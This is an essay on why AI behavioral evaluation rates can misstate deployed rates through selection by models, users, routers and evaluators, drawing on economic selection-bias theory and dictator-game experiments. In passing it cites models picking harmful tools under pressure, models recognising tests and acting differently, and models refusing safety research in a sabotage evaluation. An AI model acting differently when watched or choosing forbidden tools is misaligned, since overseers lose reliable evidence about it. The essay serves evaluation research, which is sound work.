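# How selection into tasks can make AI behavioral evaluations misleading

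## What a forced test measures and who picks the situation in use

A behavioral evaluation is a test of how an AI model tends to act. An evaluator writes a situation, puts the model in it and records, for example, whether it flatters a user who is wrong or deletes a file it had no permission to touch. Companies and government institutes run such tests before a model's release and usually report a rate, the share of situations in which the behavior appeared. After release, the model is used in situations that the evaluators didn't write. People decide what to ask it, software sometimes routes their requests to a related model instead, and the model can decline requests. The rates in testing and in use may therefore differ, even if the model always behaves the same way in the same situation. Economists know this problem from experiments on people, who outside the laboratory avoid some of the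 situations it puts them in.

### Ability and tendency

Many AI tests measure capabilities, such as whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion), so a single failure is only weak evidence that the system lacks the ability.

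Behavioral evaluations aim to measure tendencies, which the field calls propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability helps or at worst makes no difference, while too much or too little of a tendency can do harm. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average payoff ($15, against $10 and $5), but a timid chooser will take the certain $10 and a reckless one will take the 1% chance.

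*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a current tool for building such tests. A researcher describes a behavior, and a language model writes scenarios designed to bring it out. Another model plays the user and any software the tested model calls on, continuing until the behavior appears or the turns run out. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the share scoring 7 or more is called the "elicitation rate". The best judge's scores agreed well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts). The rate measures how often the scenarios bring out the behavior, not how common it is in use, which the paper says evaluators generally do not know. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently drew out the behavior and others consistently failed to. The average for the whole set therefore depends heavily on how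 many of each kind the model happened to write.

In a forced-scenario evaluation, the evaluator fixes the situation and the model must act in it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a nearly pure example. The model works as an agent, using software tools to complete a set task. It has a safe tool and a harmful tool, and its instructions state that both achieve the same end and warn it against the harmful one. Every valid call to the safe tool then returns an error, while messages add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool under pressure. The great strength of this design is that the task, tools, obstacle and pressure are the same for every model, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. But the 79% does not measure how often, in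 ordinary work, a safe tool keeps failing while a harmful substitute is available.

### Who picks the situation

The deployed rate of a behavior is how often it occurs across the situations that arise in real use. Selection is any process that makes some of those situations more likely than others to reach a given model, and a selector is whoever or whatever does the selecting. The evaluator is the only selector in a forced test, but in real use the selectors are the model, its users and routing software, often in combination.

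A model selects which situations it faces whenever it refuses a request. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to her landlord in the name of a law firm she has not hired. If the model declines at once, it never has to decide whether to invent a case number, and whatever it would have done at that point harms nobody. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave four models research tasks inside a simulated AI company to see whether any would sabotage safety work. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused research that the models described as inappropriate or concerning. The model running the test could then rewind the conversation and try another approach. Rewinding helps testers find out what a model would do if it didn't refuse,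 but it makes the results harder to count, and Souly and colleagues keep three separate figures: the outcome on the last branch of the conversation, on any branch, and on average over the branches.

Misbehavior rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are calculated over all requests or only accepted ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests and misbehaves on 20% of those it accepts, so it misbehaves on 2% of all requests. A test that rewinds until the model accepts would measure 20%, assuming the model behaves the same whether it was coaxed into accepting or accepted willingly. Both figures are correct. The evaluator gets 2% by measuring from the request, which counts refusals as good behavior, and 20% by measuring only from acceptance, which excludes them.

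Users select by deciding what to ask and which model to ask. Someone might use the most capable model to fix a stubborn bug and a faster one to write a birthday poem. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that its customers used Opus, then its most capable class of model, more for tasks that command higher wages. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites figures from the same report showing that among paying users of the Claude app, 55% chose Opus for coding and 45% for educational tasks. Two models with the same behavioral tendencies would then build up different records simply because users gave one of them more coding tasks.

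A router is software that decides which of several models answers a request. When ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, a person might have got a recipe from a fast model and then help with a tax form from one that reasoned at length, without choosing either model. The Decoder reported that some users found this opaque and unreliable. ChatGPT also switched people to a smaller model after 3,000 messages a week in the "Thinking" mode. Under GPT-6, users have regained some of that choice. OpenAI says that on the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting does not automatically move a complex request to a higher level of thinking.

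### Why a test and use can disagree

A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting where it was measured. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term this way for AI evaluations. Evaluators can assess external validity only after they name a target population, which is the set of situations they want to draw conclusions about. For a customer-service model, that might be next month's customer messages. The measured rate can differ from the rate in the target population for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

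One source of error is that the model notices the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, treat the ability to tell tests from real use as separate from any tendency to act on it. A model may behave better than it would in real use because it thinks it is being observed, or worse because it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

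The mix of inputs in an evaluation may also differ from the mix in deployment, which Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, calls distributional invalidity. In an earlier edition of its index, Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai, so a benchmark that gives every task equal weight does not reflect that use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of models that developers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Presumably the benchmarks included few of the conversations in which warmth leads to such errors.

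Checking scenarios for realism helps less here than one might hope. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a behavioral test of 24 models, people with AI expertise rated 100 of the scenarios on several criteria, including how likely each was in real AI use, and the ratings were favorable. This is a sound check against absurd scenarios, but a set of plausible scenarios can still include rare situations far more often than they occur in real use.

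Differences between a test and real use are hardest to correct when they involve features the evaluator did not record. A test and a month of real traffic might contain the same proportion of medical questions, but the real questions might leave out the one symptom that matters. If nobody labeled questions as complete or incomplete, matching the proportion of medical questions won't correct for the missing symptom.

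Selection can produce a different mix of situations, and unrecorded differences between them, without any change in the model. With evaluation awareness, the model responds differently to an otherwise identical situation because it has recognized the test. The two problems therefore need different remedies. More convincing simulated tools and users may keep a model from recognizing the test, but they don't help the evaluator learn how often the simulated situation comes up in use.

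The two problems overlap because a skewed choice of tasks can itself reveal to a model that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues separate awareness that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking reply from a tool, from awareness that comes from the task. A model that nobody yet trusts with high-stakes work could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such work, however realistic the environment. They add that if tasks had the same distribution in evaluation and deployment, they would raise the same suspicion in both, and the test would still represent use reasonably well.

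### Easy and hard situations

The mix of easy and hard situations can greatly change a model's overall failure rate, even if its failure rate on each kind stays the same. Suppose a model fails in 1% of easy situations and 30% of hard ones, and an evaluator tests it on equal numbers of each. The measured failure rate is the average, 15.5%. If 98% of the situations in real use are easy, the deployed rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or 1.58%. In a million conversations that is 15,800 failures, while applying the test's rate to real use would have predicted 155,000.

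| | Share easy | Share hard | Failure rate, easy | Failure rate, hard | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50% | 50% | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Use, same hard cases as the test | 98% | 2% | 1% | 30% | 1.58% |
| Use, worse hard cases | 98% | 2% | 1% | 60% | 2.18% |

The mix of easy and hard situations can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model that fails in 3% of easy situations and 10% of hard ones fails 6.5% of the time on the test, so it looks much safer than the first. In use it fails 3.14% of the time, about twice as often as the first model.

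So far the error is easy to correct, because an evaluator who knows the 98% can reweight the test results and get 1.58% without running anything new. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reweighting for several well-known benchmarks, which are usually scored by averaging over tasks without accounting for how often users bring each one.

Reweighting fails in the last row of the table. Suppose the model fails on 60% of the hard cases that occur in use. The deployed failure rate is then 2.18%, but an evaluator who reweights by "easy" and "hard" still gets 1.58%, missing more than a quarter of the failures. This can happen even if the model behaves the same way in every particular situation. The hard half of the test may have contained two sorts of problem, two thirds of them awkward (15% failure) and one third nasty (60% failure), which average out at 30%. If people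 solve the awkward ones themselves and bring only the nasty ones to the model, the failure rate on hard cases in use will be 60%. The label "hard" is too coarse to separate the problems people bring from the ones they keep, and a larger test with the same labels would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. The gap has a compact general formula, and List (2026) argues in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term* that it is the same whether people select themselves into an experiment or into a treatment.

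An evaluator could look for the 60% among real failures, but only with some care about which ones. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. The evidence is therefore also subject to selection. Complaints probably over-represent conversations in which the user could see that something had gone wrong, and miss those in which the model was wrong but the user left satisfied. Analysts can model how cases reach graders, but they cannot confirm from the graded cases alone that they have modeled the process correctly.

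### Three questions for one test

An evaluator may want to know whether a model can do something, whether it would do it when put in a given situation, or how often it will happen. Much of the confusion over test results comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Forced tests work well for measuring what a model can do. Evaluators can use a contrived prompt to find out whether a model can write working malicious code, and it matters little that few users would write that prompt. Forced tests also work for finding out what a model would do in a particular situation, provided that it does not treat the situation as a test. The evaluator has to create the situation because waiting for it to arise in use could take years and might do real harm.

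Answers to this conditional question need not depend on the mix of scenarios. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single propensity score is sensitive to the benchmark's mix of situations, and they propose estimating an underlying trait instead. Each situation gets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the chance that a model with trait level θ succeeds is proportional to σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharply success falls away outside the limits. A model whose θ lies well inside the limits will nearly always succeed. Trait levels estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks held out from it, which is good evidence that θ describes the model and not merely the scenarios. But even a perfect estimate of θ would not show how often the model succeeds in deployment, because that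 also depends on the limits of the situations users bring and how often they bring each one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI also distinguish stress-testing a model in very unlikely situations from estimating how often it will misbehave in use. They think traditional evaluations remain crucial for stress-testing but are poor at estimating how often a model will misbehave, because the prompts are too narrow in range, come from a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and are often recognizable as tests.

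Sampling real traffic can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of turning up in a sample of a million. A forced test can put the model directly in the dangerous situation and show that it fails there half the time. Users, routers and the model's own refusals determine how often that situation arises in use, and therefore whether the failures cause one disaster a year or one a day.

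## How selection biases a measured rate

A forced test gives too high a failure rate if the situations that reach the model in use are mostly ones it handles well, and too low a rate if they are mostly ones it handles badly. List, an economist at the University of Chicago, derives an exact formula for the size of this gap in experiments on people, and the same algebra applies to situations and AI models.

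### The formula

List considers a population, some of whom enter a study of, say, a job-training program. For each person, *b* is how much the program would change their earnings, and *P* is 1 if they enter the study and 0 if not. E is an average over the population, so E(*P*) is the share of people who enter and E(*b*) is the average effect, which the experimenter wants to know. The study can measure only the average effect among those who enter, E(*b* | *P* = 1).

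Multiplying *b* by *P* leaves the entrants' effects as they are and sets everyone else's to zero. Dividing the average of that product by the share who enter therefore gives the entrants' average:

E(*b* | *P* = 1) = E(*Pb*) / E(*P*)

The covariance of *P* and *b*, which is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, is by definition

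Cov(*P*, *b*) = E(*Pb*) − E(*P*) × E(*b*)

Dividing this by E(*P*) and substituting the first equation gives the result:

E(*b* | *P* = 1) − E(*b*) = Cov(*P*, *b*) / E(*P*)

If the people who would gain most from the program are more likely to sign up, the covariance is positive and the study overstates what the program would do for everyone. Economists have long distrusted comparisons between people who chose a treatment and people who didn't. List shows that the bias in those comparisons contains the same covariance term, with a marker for taking the treatment in place of *P*. Randomly assigning the treatment removes that bias among the people who signed up, but it doesn't affect who signs up.

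List does not apply any of this to AI. To do so, we can change the unit from a person to a situation, with *b* as the model's failure rate in that situation and *P* marking whether the situation reaches the model. The algebra still holds because it works for any set of numbers, but selection now affects the target instead of the study. List's study covers a selected group and its target is everyone, whereas a forced test puts the model in every situation on the evaluator's list and selection happens in use. A positive covariance therefore makes the estimate from a forced test too low, although it makes the estimate from List's study too high. This version also treats *b* as fixed for each situation, so it leaves out any change in behavior caused by evaluation awareness.

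### Four kinds of situation

Suppose a shop uses an AI model to answer its customers, and the model fails when it makes a promise the shop can't keep. Customers have four equally common kinds of problem, and staff take over some of the conversations before they reach the model.

| Problem | Failure rate | Chance of reaching the model | The same chances, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 2% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
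| Returning an item | 4% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A disputed charge | 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A threat to sue | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A forced test with equal numbers of each kind gives the plain average of the failure rates, 14%. If there are 1,000 real problems of each kind, the model gets 900, 800, 500 and 100 of them, or 2,300 in all. It fails on 18, 32, 50 and 40 of these, or 140 in all. Its failure rate on the problems it gets is therefore 6.1%, less than half the rate in the test.

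The formula gives the same answer. E(*Pb*) is 140 failures out of 4,000 problems, or 3.5%, and E(*P*) is 0.575. The covariance is 3.5 − 0.575 × 14 = −4.55 percentage points. Dividing by 0.575 gives a bias of −7.9 points, so the measured rate is 14 − 7.9 = 6.1%.

If the chances are reversed, perhaps because customers look up their orders on the website and ask the model only when something has gone wrong, the model again gets 2,300 problems but fails on 462 of them. The covariance is now +3.5 points and the rate in use is 20.1%, so the test's 14% is too low by nearly a third, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

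Survey statisticians have a version of the formula that shows what makes the gap large. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, studies people who don't answer surveys, and splits the covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average):

bias ≈ correlation × spread of entry chances × spread of outcomes / average entry chance

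In the shop, with the chances in their original order, this is −0.96 × 0.311 × 15.3 / 0.575, or −7.9 points again. A low entry rate doesn't cause bias by itself, but it allows a larger bias. If the model received a random 1% of all problems, every problem would have the same chance of entry, so the spread of chances would be zero and the rate in use would be 14%. Bethlehem shows that the bias can be at most the spread of outcomes times √(1/*p* − 1), where *p* is the average entry chance. This limit is 0.8 times the spread for a survey that 60% of people answer, and 8.6 times the spread for a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in.

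More data doesn't shrink this kind of error the way it shrinks random error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews an exact form of the identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. The error of a sample average equals the correlation between inclusion and outcome, times √((1 − *f*)/*f*), times the spread of outcomes, where *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. The number of cases matters only through that fraction. Meng calls the result the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A company with a hundred million conversations from its strongest model can state very precisely how often that model fails on the requests it gets, but those conversations don't show how the same model would have done on the requests that went to a cheaper one.

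The correlation is hard to determine in advance. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates it state by state for the 2024 US presidential election, which was possible because the final count showed how the whole electorate voted. Evaluators have no equivalent count before a model is released.

### Matching the entry process

So far the target has been everyone, or every situation on the list. List also gives a general form in which the target has an entry process of its own. With *P*\* marking entry in the target setting, the bias is

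E(*b* | *P* = 1) − E(*b* | *P*\* = 1)

and it vanishes when the process that brings units into the study matches the process that brings them into the target. A study made up of volunteers gives the right answer about a program that will itself take volunteers, provided they know similar things about it and face similar costs. The way to remove the bias is therefore to copy the selection that happens in the target setting, which may be anything but random. For an AI model that can decline requests in use, a test that lets it decline on the same terms is closer to the target than one that forces it to go on.

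The general form also compares the test with use directly, so it doesn't need an average over "all situations." Unlike a country's adults, the situations a model might meet can't all be listed, so that average would depend on who drew up the list.

Evaluators also select, so *P* is rarely the same for every situation in a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes experiments on unsanctioned behavior by AI models. The first versions typically produced no such behavior, so the researchers kept changing the environment until they found a version that did. Some of the scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* are jailbreak attempts and other attacks, included to probe the models' limits rather than to represent typical use. Both choices are reasonable, because a test that produces no failures provides little information, but both link inclusion in the test to the failure rate.

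Applying the formula once to the test and once to use, and subtracting, separates the two sources of error:

error of the test = Cov(*P*, *b*) / E(*P*) − Cov(*P*\*, *b*) / E(*P*\*)

Suppose the shop's evaluator keeps every lawsuit scenario, half of those about disputed charges, a fifth of those about returns and a tenth of those about orders. The test then measures a rate of 25.6%, while the rate in use is 6.1%. Of the 19.5 points of error, 11.6 come from the evaluator's choice of scenarios and 7.9 from staff keeping the angriest customers away from the model.

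A benchmark score can accurately describe a model's behavior on the benchmark and still be a biased estimate of its behavior in use. List makes a similar point about experimenters who define their target as "the average effect for our sample". He accepts that this average is a valid number for a real group of people, but objects when somebody uses it to decide about a different group without saying so, because that brings the bias back. Safety scores are open to the same objection, since they exist largely to help people decide whether to release a model, and that decision depends on how the model will behave in use.

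### Why entry and outcome go together

The formula applies whatever the reason for the covariance, but predicting the covariance's sign requires knowing how units come to enter. Economists call it sorting when people enter or avoid situations according to their own preferences, and their basic model of it comes from a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy. *Self-selection* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains the model with Roy's own example, in which people live by hunting rabbits or fishing and each person takes up the trade that would pay them more. The average income of fishermen is then the average for people who chose to fish, and a randomly chosen person who took up fishing might earn much more or less. Comparing incomes in the two trades therefore mixes a real difference between the trades with a difference between the people in them.

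The people who choose an activity may be the best or the worst at it. Williams shows this with a version of the economist George Borjas's model of migration. If skill in one country carries over well to another, skilled people gain most by moving to the country with more unequal incomes, because skill earns a larger premium there. Unskilled people gain most by moving the other way. Norway had more unequal incomes than the United States in the late nineteenth century, so under the model, emigrants should have come from the lower end of Norwegian society. Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson matched census records from the two countries and found this among men born in towns, though the evidence for men born in the countryside was mixed. Everyone in the model wants higher pay, and whether the best or the worst workers leave depends on what they could earn by staying.

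List uses the same idea for signing up to an experiment. A person enters when

γ × (expected gain) + (fees, free time, distance and other practical matters) − (chance factors) ≥ 0

where γ is the weight the person puts on the expected gain. Entry and the true gain can become correlated through any of the three parts. People may have some idea of how much they would benefit. The practical matters may be related to the benefit, as when people with weak job prospects have more free time for a training course and also gain more or less from it than others would. The chance factors may be related to it as well.

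### Levels and effects

In List's derivation, *b* is an effect, the difference between the outcome with the program and the outcome without it. AI evaluations mostly report levels, such as the share of situations in which a model failed. List gives the matching formula for levels in a footnote: the bias is the share of units that stay out, times the average for those that enter minus the average for those that don't. In the shop, the model fails on 6.1% of the problems it gets and would have failed on 24.7% of those it doesn't, a gap of −18.6 points. Since 42.5% of problems stay out, the bias is 0.425 × −18.6, or −7.9 points, the same as before.

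Selection can distort a level without distorting an effect. If a tight deadline adds 3 points to the model's failure rate on all four kinds of problem, a test will find an effect of 3 points whichever problems it includes, while the level could be anything between 2% and 40%. *Propensity Inference* relies on similar reasoning. The researchers tried their changes on randomly sampled combinations of factors, and they think their conclusions about which factors matter most don't depend much on how they arrived at the final environments. This reasoning doesn't apply to the overall rate of bad behavior, because they changed the environments to raise it.

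List also points out that participants' ignorance about an experiment helps more in some cases than in others. Economists usually recruit for laboratory experiments with a flyer that offers money for an hour of decision-making and doesn't describe the content. People who know nothing about the experiment can't sort themselves by what they expect to gain from it, which helps if the experiment measures an effect and their practical reasons for coming are unrelated to that effect. It doesn't help if the experiment measures generosity and generous people are more likely to volunteer, because the trait being measured then affects who takes part. AI models in use often face this second problem. How complicated or heated a customer's problem is affects both whether it reaches the model and whether the model fails.

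### How large the bias can be

To calculate the size of the bias from a correlation, economists usually assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose people's inclination to enter follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above some cutoff enters. The entrants' average inclination is then the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it, which is called the inverse Mills ratio, λ. It is 0.80 when half the people enter and 2.42 when one in fifty does, because a smaller group of entrants comes from further out in the tail. If *b* also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the inclination to enter, the entrants' average *b* exceeds the population's by ρ × σ × λ.

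*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman 1977), a working paper published as an article in 1979, established the ratio in economics. Heckman was studying what determines women's wages, but he had wage data only for women with jobs. He showed that an analysis of working women omits a term proportional to λ, which varies from woman to woman, and that the omission can produce false findings. For example, having children affects whether a woman works, so in data on working women alone it may seem to affect what employers pay, even if it doesn't. Logs of AI use could mislead in the same way. If a model accepts polite requests more readily, the polite requests it accepts will include a larger share of difficult ones, and politeness will seem to make the model fail.

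Heckman also found that the same selection into work can bias one estimate much more than another. In a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, he found important selection bias in estimates of how much they worked but little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wage. By analogy, a model's refusals might greatly change its measured rate of helping with fraud but not its measured rate of arithmetic errors, so a correction worked out for one behavior may be wrong for another.

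List uses the bell-curve formula to estimate roughly how large the bias might be in a typical experiment. He assumes a modest correlation of 0.3 between gains and the inclination to enter, and a standard deviation of gains equal to the average gain. The proportional bias is the error divided by the true average.

| Share who enter | Inverse Mills ratio | Proportional bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
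| 25% | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.73 |

A program that truly raises an outcome by 10% would appear to raise it by 12.4% if half of those invited signed up, by 15.3% if one in ten did, and by 17.3% if one in fifty did. The correlation is assumed rather than measured, and List recommends that experimenters report how their conclusions change as it varies.

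These figures don't apply to rare AI failures, because failure rates across situations are then far from bell-shaped. Suppose a model fails half the time in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.05%, and the standard deviation is about 32 times the average, whereas List assumed that the two were equal. If 10% of situations reach the model in use, the formula with a correlation of 0.3 gives a failure rate of 0.88%. The true rate can't exceed 0.5%, even if that 10% includes every bad situation. With a correlation of −0.3, the formula gives a rate below zero. A correlation of 0.3 is impossible here, because a quantity that is zero in 999 cases out of 1,000 can have a correlation of at most about 0.11 with a bell-shaped inclination to enter. The 10% figure alone shows only that the rate in use is between 0 and 0.5%, depending on how many of the bad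 situations get through.

Rescaling the failure rates to keep them between 0 and 1 removes the impossible values, but the estimates can still be wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information would succeed with older Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the rescaled probabilities were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that used only the ten highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source, so these errors came from using ordinary requests to predict extreme ones, not from selection.

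Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, prove that most of the Roy model's main implications hold without a bell curve, as long as differences in skill follow a log-concave distribution, which roughly means one with a single peak and tails that thin out quickly. Failure rates that are zero almost everywhere and 50% in a few places don't have that shape either. The covariance formula holds in all these cases because it doesn't assume any shape, but using it requires knowing the failure rates and entry chances themselves.

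### Which way each selector pushes

Even without those numbers, we can use a rule for how situations reach the model to predict whether a forced test is likely to overestimate or underestimate the rate. The rules below are simple versions of Roy's, applied to situations instead of people.

| Selector | A situation reaches the model if | Forced test's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model | the risk it perceives is below its limit | Too high |
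| Users going by expected success | they think the model will probably succeed | Too high |
| Users going by need | the model's help is worth more than the trouble of asking | Too low |
| Router, for a cheap model | the predicted difficulty is below a cutoff | Too high |
| Router, for a strong model | the predicted difficulty is above the cutoff | Too low |

The prediction for the model depends on whether it can tell which situations are dangerous. Suppose it declines anything that mentions weapons, including a museum's request for a label on a medieval sword, and accepts every medical question, including those it answers wrongly. It is then turning away situations it would have handled well and keeping those it handles badly, so a forced test would read too low. Refusals are likeliest to lower the deployed rate of behaviors the model can see coming. A model that doesn't notice when it is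 flattering someone has no reason to leave the conversation. (An agent may also land itself in a difficult situation through its own earlier actions, which no rule about incoming requests covers.)

Users' choices about when to ask a model for help can raise or lower its measured failure rate. As with the Norwegian emigrants, those choices depend on the alternative, which here is doing the task alone. Suppose someone succeeds at easy tasks 95% of the time alone and 98% with the model's help, and at hard tasks 20% of the time alone and 60% with help. They may not bother to ask about the easy tasks, but they will ask about the hard ones. The measured failure rate is then 40%, whereas a test that forced them to use the model on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks would find 21%.

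When users give a model the tasks they expect it to do well, it will do those tasks well only if their expectations are right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people who see a model answer one question guess how it will do on others. For instance, someone who sees it solve college physics problems may trust it with elementary arithmetic. The paper shows that a model which is better on every question can do worse in use if people rely on it for questions it can't answer. Suppose one model never fails on easy questions and fails on half the hard ones, while another fails on 1% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If people give the first model equal numbers of easy and hard questions but give the second only easy ones, the better model fails 25% of the time in use and the worse one 1%.

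Deliberate routing can produce a similar reversal. For example, a strong model might fail on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, while a cheap model fails on 2% and 60%. On a forced test with equal numbers of easy and hard requests, the strong model would fail 10.5% of the time and the cheap one 31%. If a router sends all the hard requests to the strong model and all the easy ones to the cheap model, their failure rates in use are 20% and 2%. The routing is good, but anyone who used those rates to choose a model for hard requests would pick the cheap one, which fails on 60% of them.

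In practice several selectors act on the same request, and their entry chances multiply. Suppose customers bring the shop's four kinds of problem to the model with chances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model, with no staff to step in, accepts them with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The combined chances are 0.09, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.09, and the model fails on 9.6% of the problems it accepts. Correcting the test's 14% for the customers' choices alone would raise it to 20.1%, and correcting for the model's refusals alone would lower it too far, to 6.1%.

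## Laboratory experiments that let people avoid a choice

An ordinary experiment puts every participant in the situation being studied, so it can't show whether people who are more likely to enter that situation behave differently in it. Economists have therefore run experiments in which some people must make a choice and others can avoid it. Many of these use the dictator game, a standard laboratory measure of generosity.

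### A game with a way out

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, some money to divide with an anonymous stranger. The stranger has to accept the division and the two don't play again, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep it all. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, report that dictators in earlier studies gave away 20% to 30% on average, and that often a majority gave something. Many economic models explain this by assuming that people care how much others end up with.

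*Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006), a working paper that led to a 2012 journal article, examined what happens when dictators can decline to play. The first experiment had 336 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, half of them dictators with €10 or $10 to divide with a stranger. Of the dictators, 83 had to play. The other 85 could instead take the full amount and leave, in which case the stranger never learned about the game. A selfish person gained nothing by leaving, since they could play and keep everything.

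When they had the option, 72% of participants left in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley. If we count those who left as sharing nothing, the average amount shared fell from €1.87 to €0.58 in Barcelona and from $2.00 to $1.21 in Berkeley. Across the two cities, the number of people who shared anything fell by half. Whether people had the option to leave was a better predictor of how much they shared than any personal characteristic Lazear and colleagues recorded, including gender, field of study, social background and whether the person had given to charity in the past year.

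These averages count every dictator, including those who left. Dividing the same money among only those who stayed gives about €2.10 and $2.40, slightly more than the forced dictators shared. Whether the option to leave reduced generosity therefore depends on who is counted. A charity counting on a given number of potential donors would see a large drop in donations, even though those who stayed gave slightly more on average. Results for an AI model that refuses some requests likewise depend on whether the refusals are counted.

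### Willing and reluctant sharers

Lazear and colleagues divide people into three types. Willing sharers would choose to play the game and give something when they play. Reluctant sharers also give something when they play but would rather avoid the game, perhaps because they would feel ashamed to keep everything. Nonsharers give nothing.

Formally, let U(*D*, *x*, *y*) be a dictator's satisfaction with *x* dollars for themselves and *y* for the stranger, where *D* is 1 if they play and 0 if they leave. With *w* dollars to divide, the best they can do by playing is the highest value of U(1, *x*, *w* − *x*) across all possible splits. Leaving with the same sum gives U(0, *w*, 0). Willing and reluctant sharers both prefer a split that gives the stranger something, but they rank playing and leaving differently:

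willing sharer: max U(1, *x*, *w* − *x*) > U(0, *w*, 0)

reluctant sharer: max U(1, *x*, *w* − *x*) < U(0, *w*, 0)

When people are forced to play a sharing game, researchers see only how they split the money. Someone who shares willingly and someone who would leave if they could may both give $4, and their results look the same. Testing more people wouldn't help, because none of them has the option to leave. A forced test of an AI model has the same limitation if the model could decline the task once deployed.

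To classify people individually, Lazear and colleagues had 94 dictators in Pittsburgh play the $10 game first without being able to leave, and then with the option of taking $10 and leaving. About a quarter were nonsharers, 29% were willing sharers and 41% were reluctant sharers, while five people fit no category. In the forced game, the willing sharers gave $4.46 on average and the reluctant sharers gave $3.10. Together, the reluctant sharers gave almost half of all the money shared in the forced game, but they gave nothing once they could leave.

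The average per dictator fell from $2.68 to $1.19, while the average among those who played rose to $2.88. Selection alone would have raised the average among those who played to about $3.35, which is what the same people gave when forced to play, so they must also have become less generous. List's covariance formula treats each person's behavior as fixed, and here that assumption is wrong by nearly 50 cents. The option to leave may not be why they gave less, however, because every dictator played the forced game first and people may give less the second time.

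A person's type can also change with the situation. In another experiment, with 192 pairs, the eventual recipient first decided whether to share $1 out of $2 with the eventual dictator. Lazear and colleagues estimate that 65% of the dictators who received the dollar were willing sharers, compared with 21% of those who received nothing. The option to leave reduced average giving in both groups, from $2.39 to $1.71 among dictators who had received the dollar and from $0.70 to $0.31 among those who hadn't. But a fifth of the dictators who had received nothing chose to play and then kept everything, even though leaving would have paid them the same, apparently because they wanted the other person to know.

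### Changing the price of entry

The Pittsburgh dictators then played more rounds in which the sum to divide grew but the payment for leaving stayed at $10. A nonsharer should enter to collect the extra money. A reluctant sharer should enter only when the extra money outweighs the discomfort of the game, and Lazear and colleagues predicted that those who gave the most would need the most extra money to enter. The table shows the results for dictators who had to hand the recipient their decision in person.

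| Sum to divide | Share who played | Average given, all dictators | Average given, those who played |
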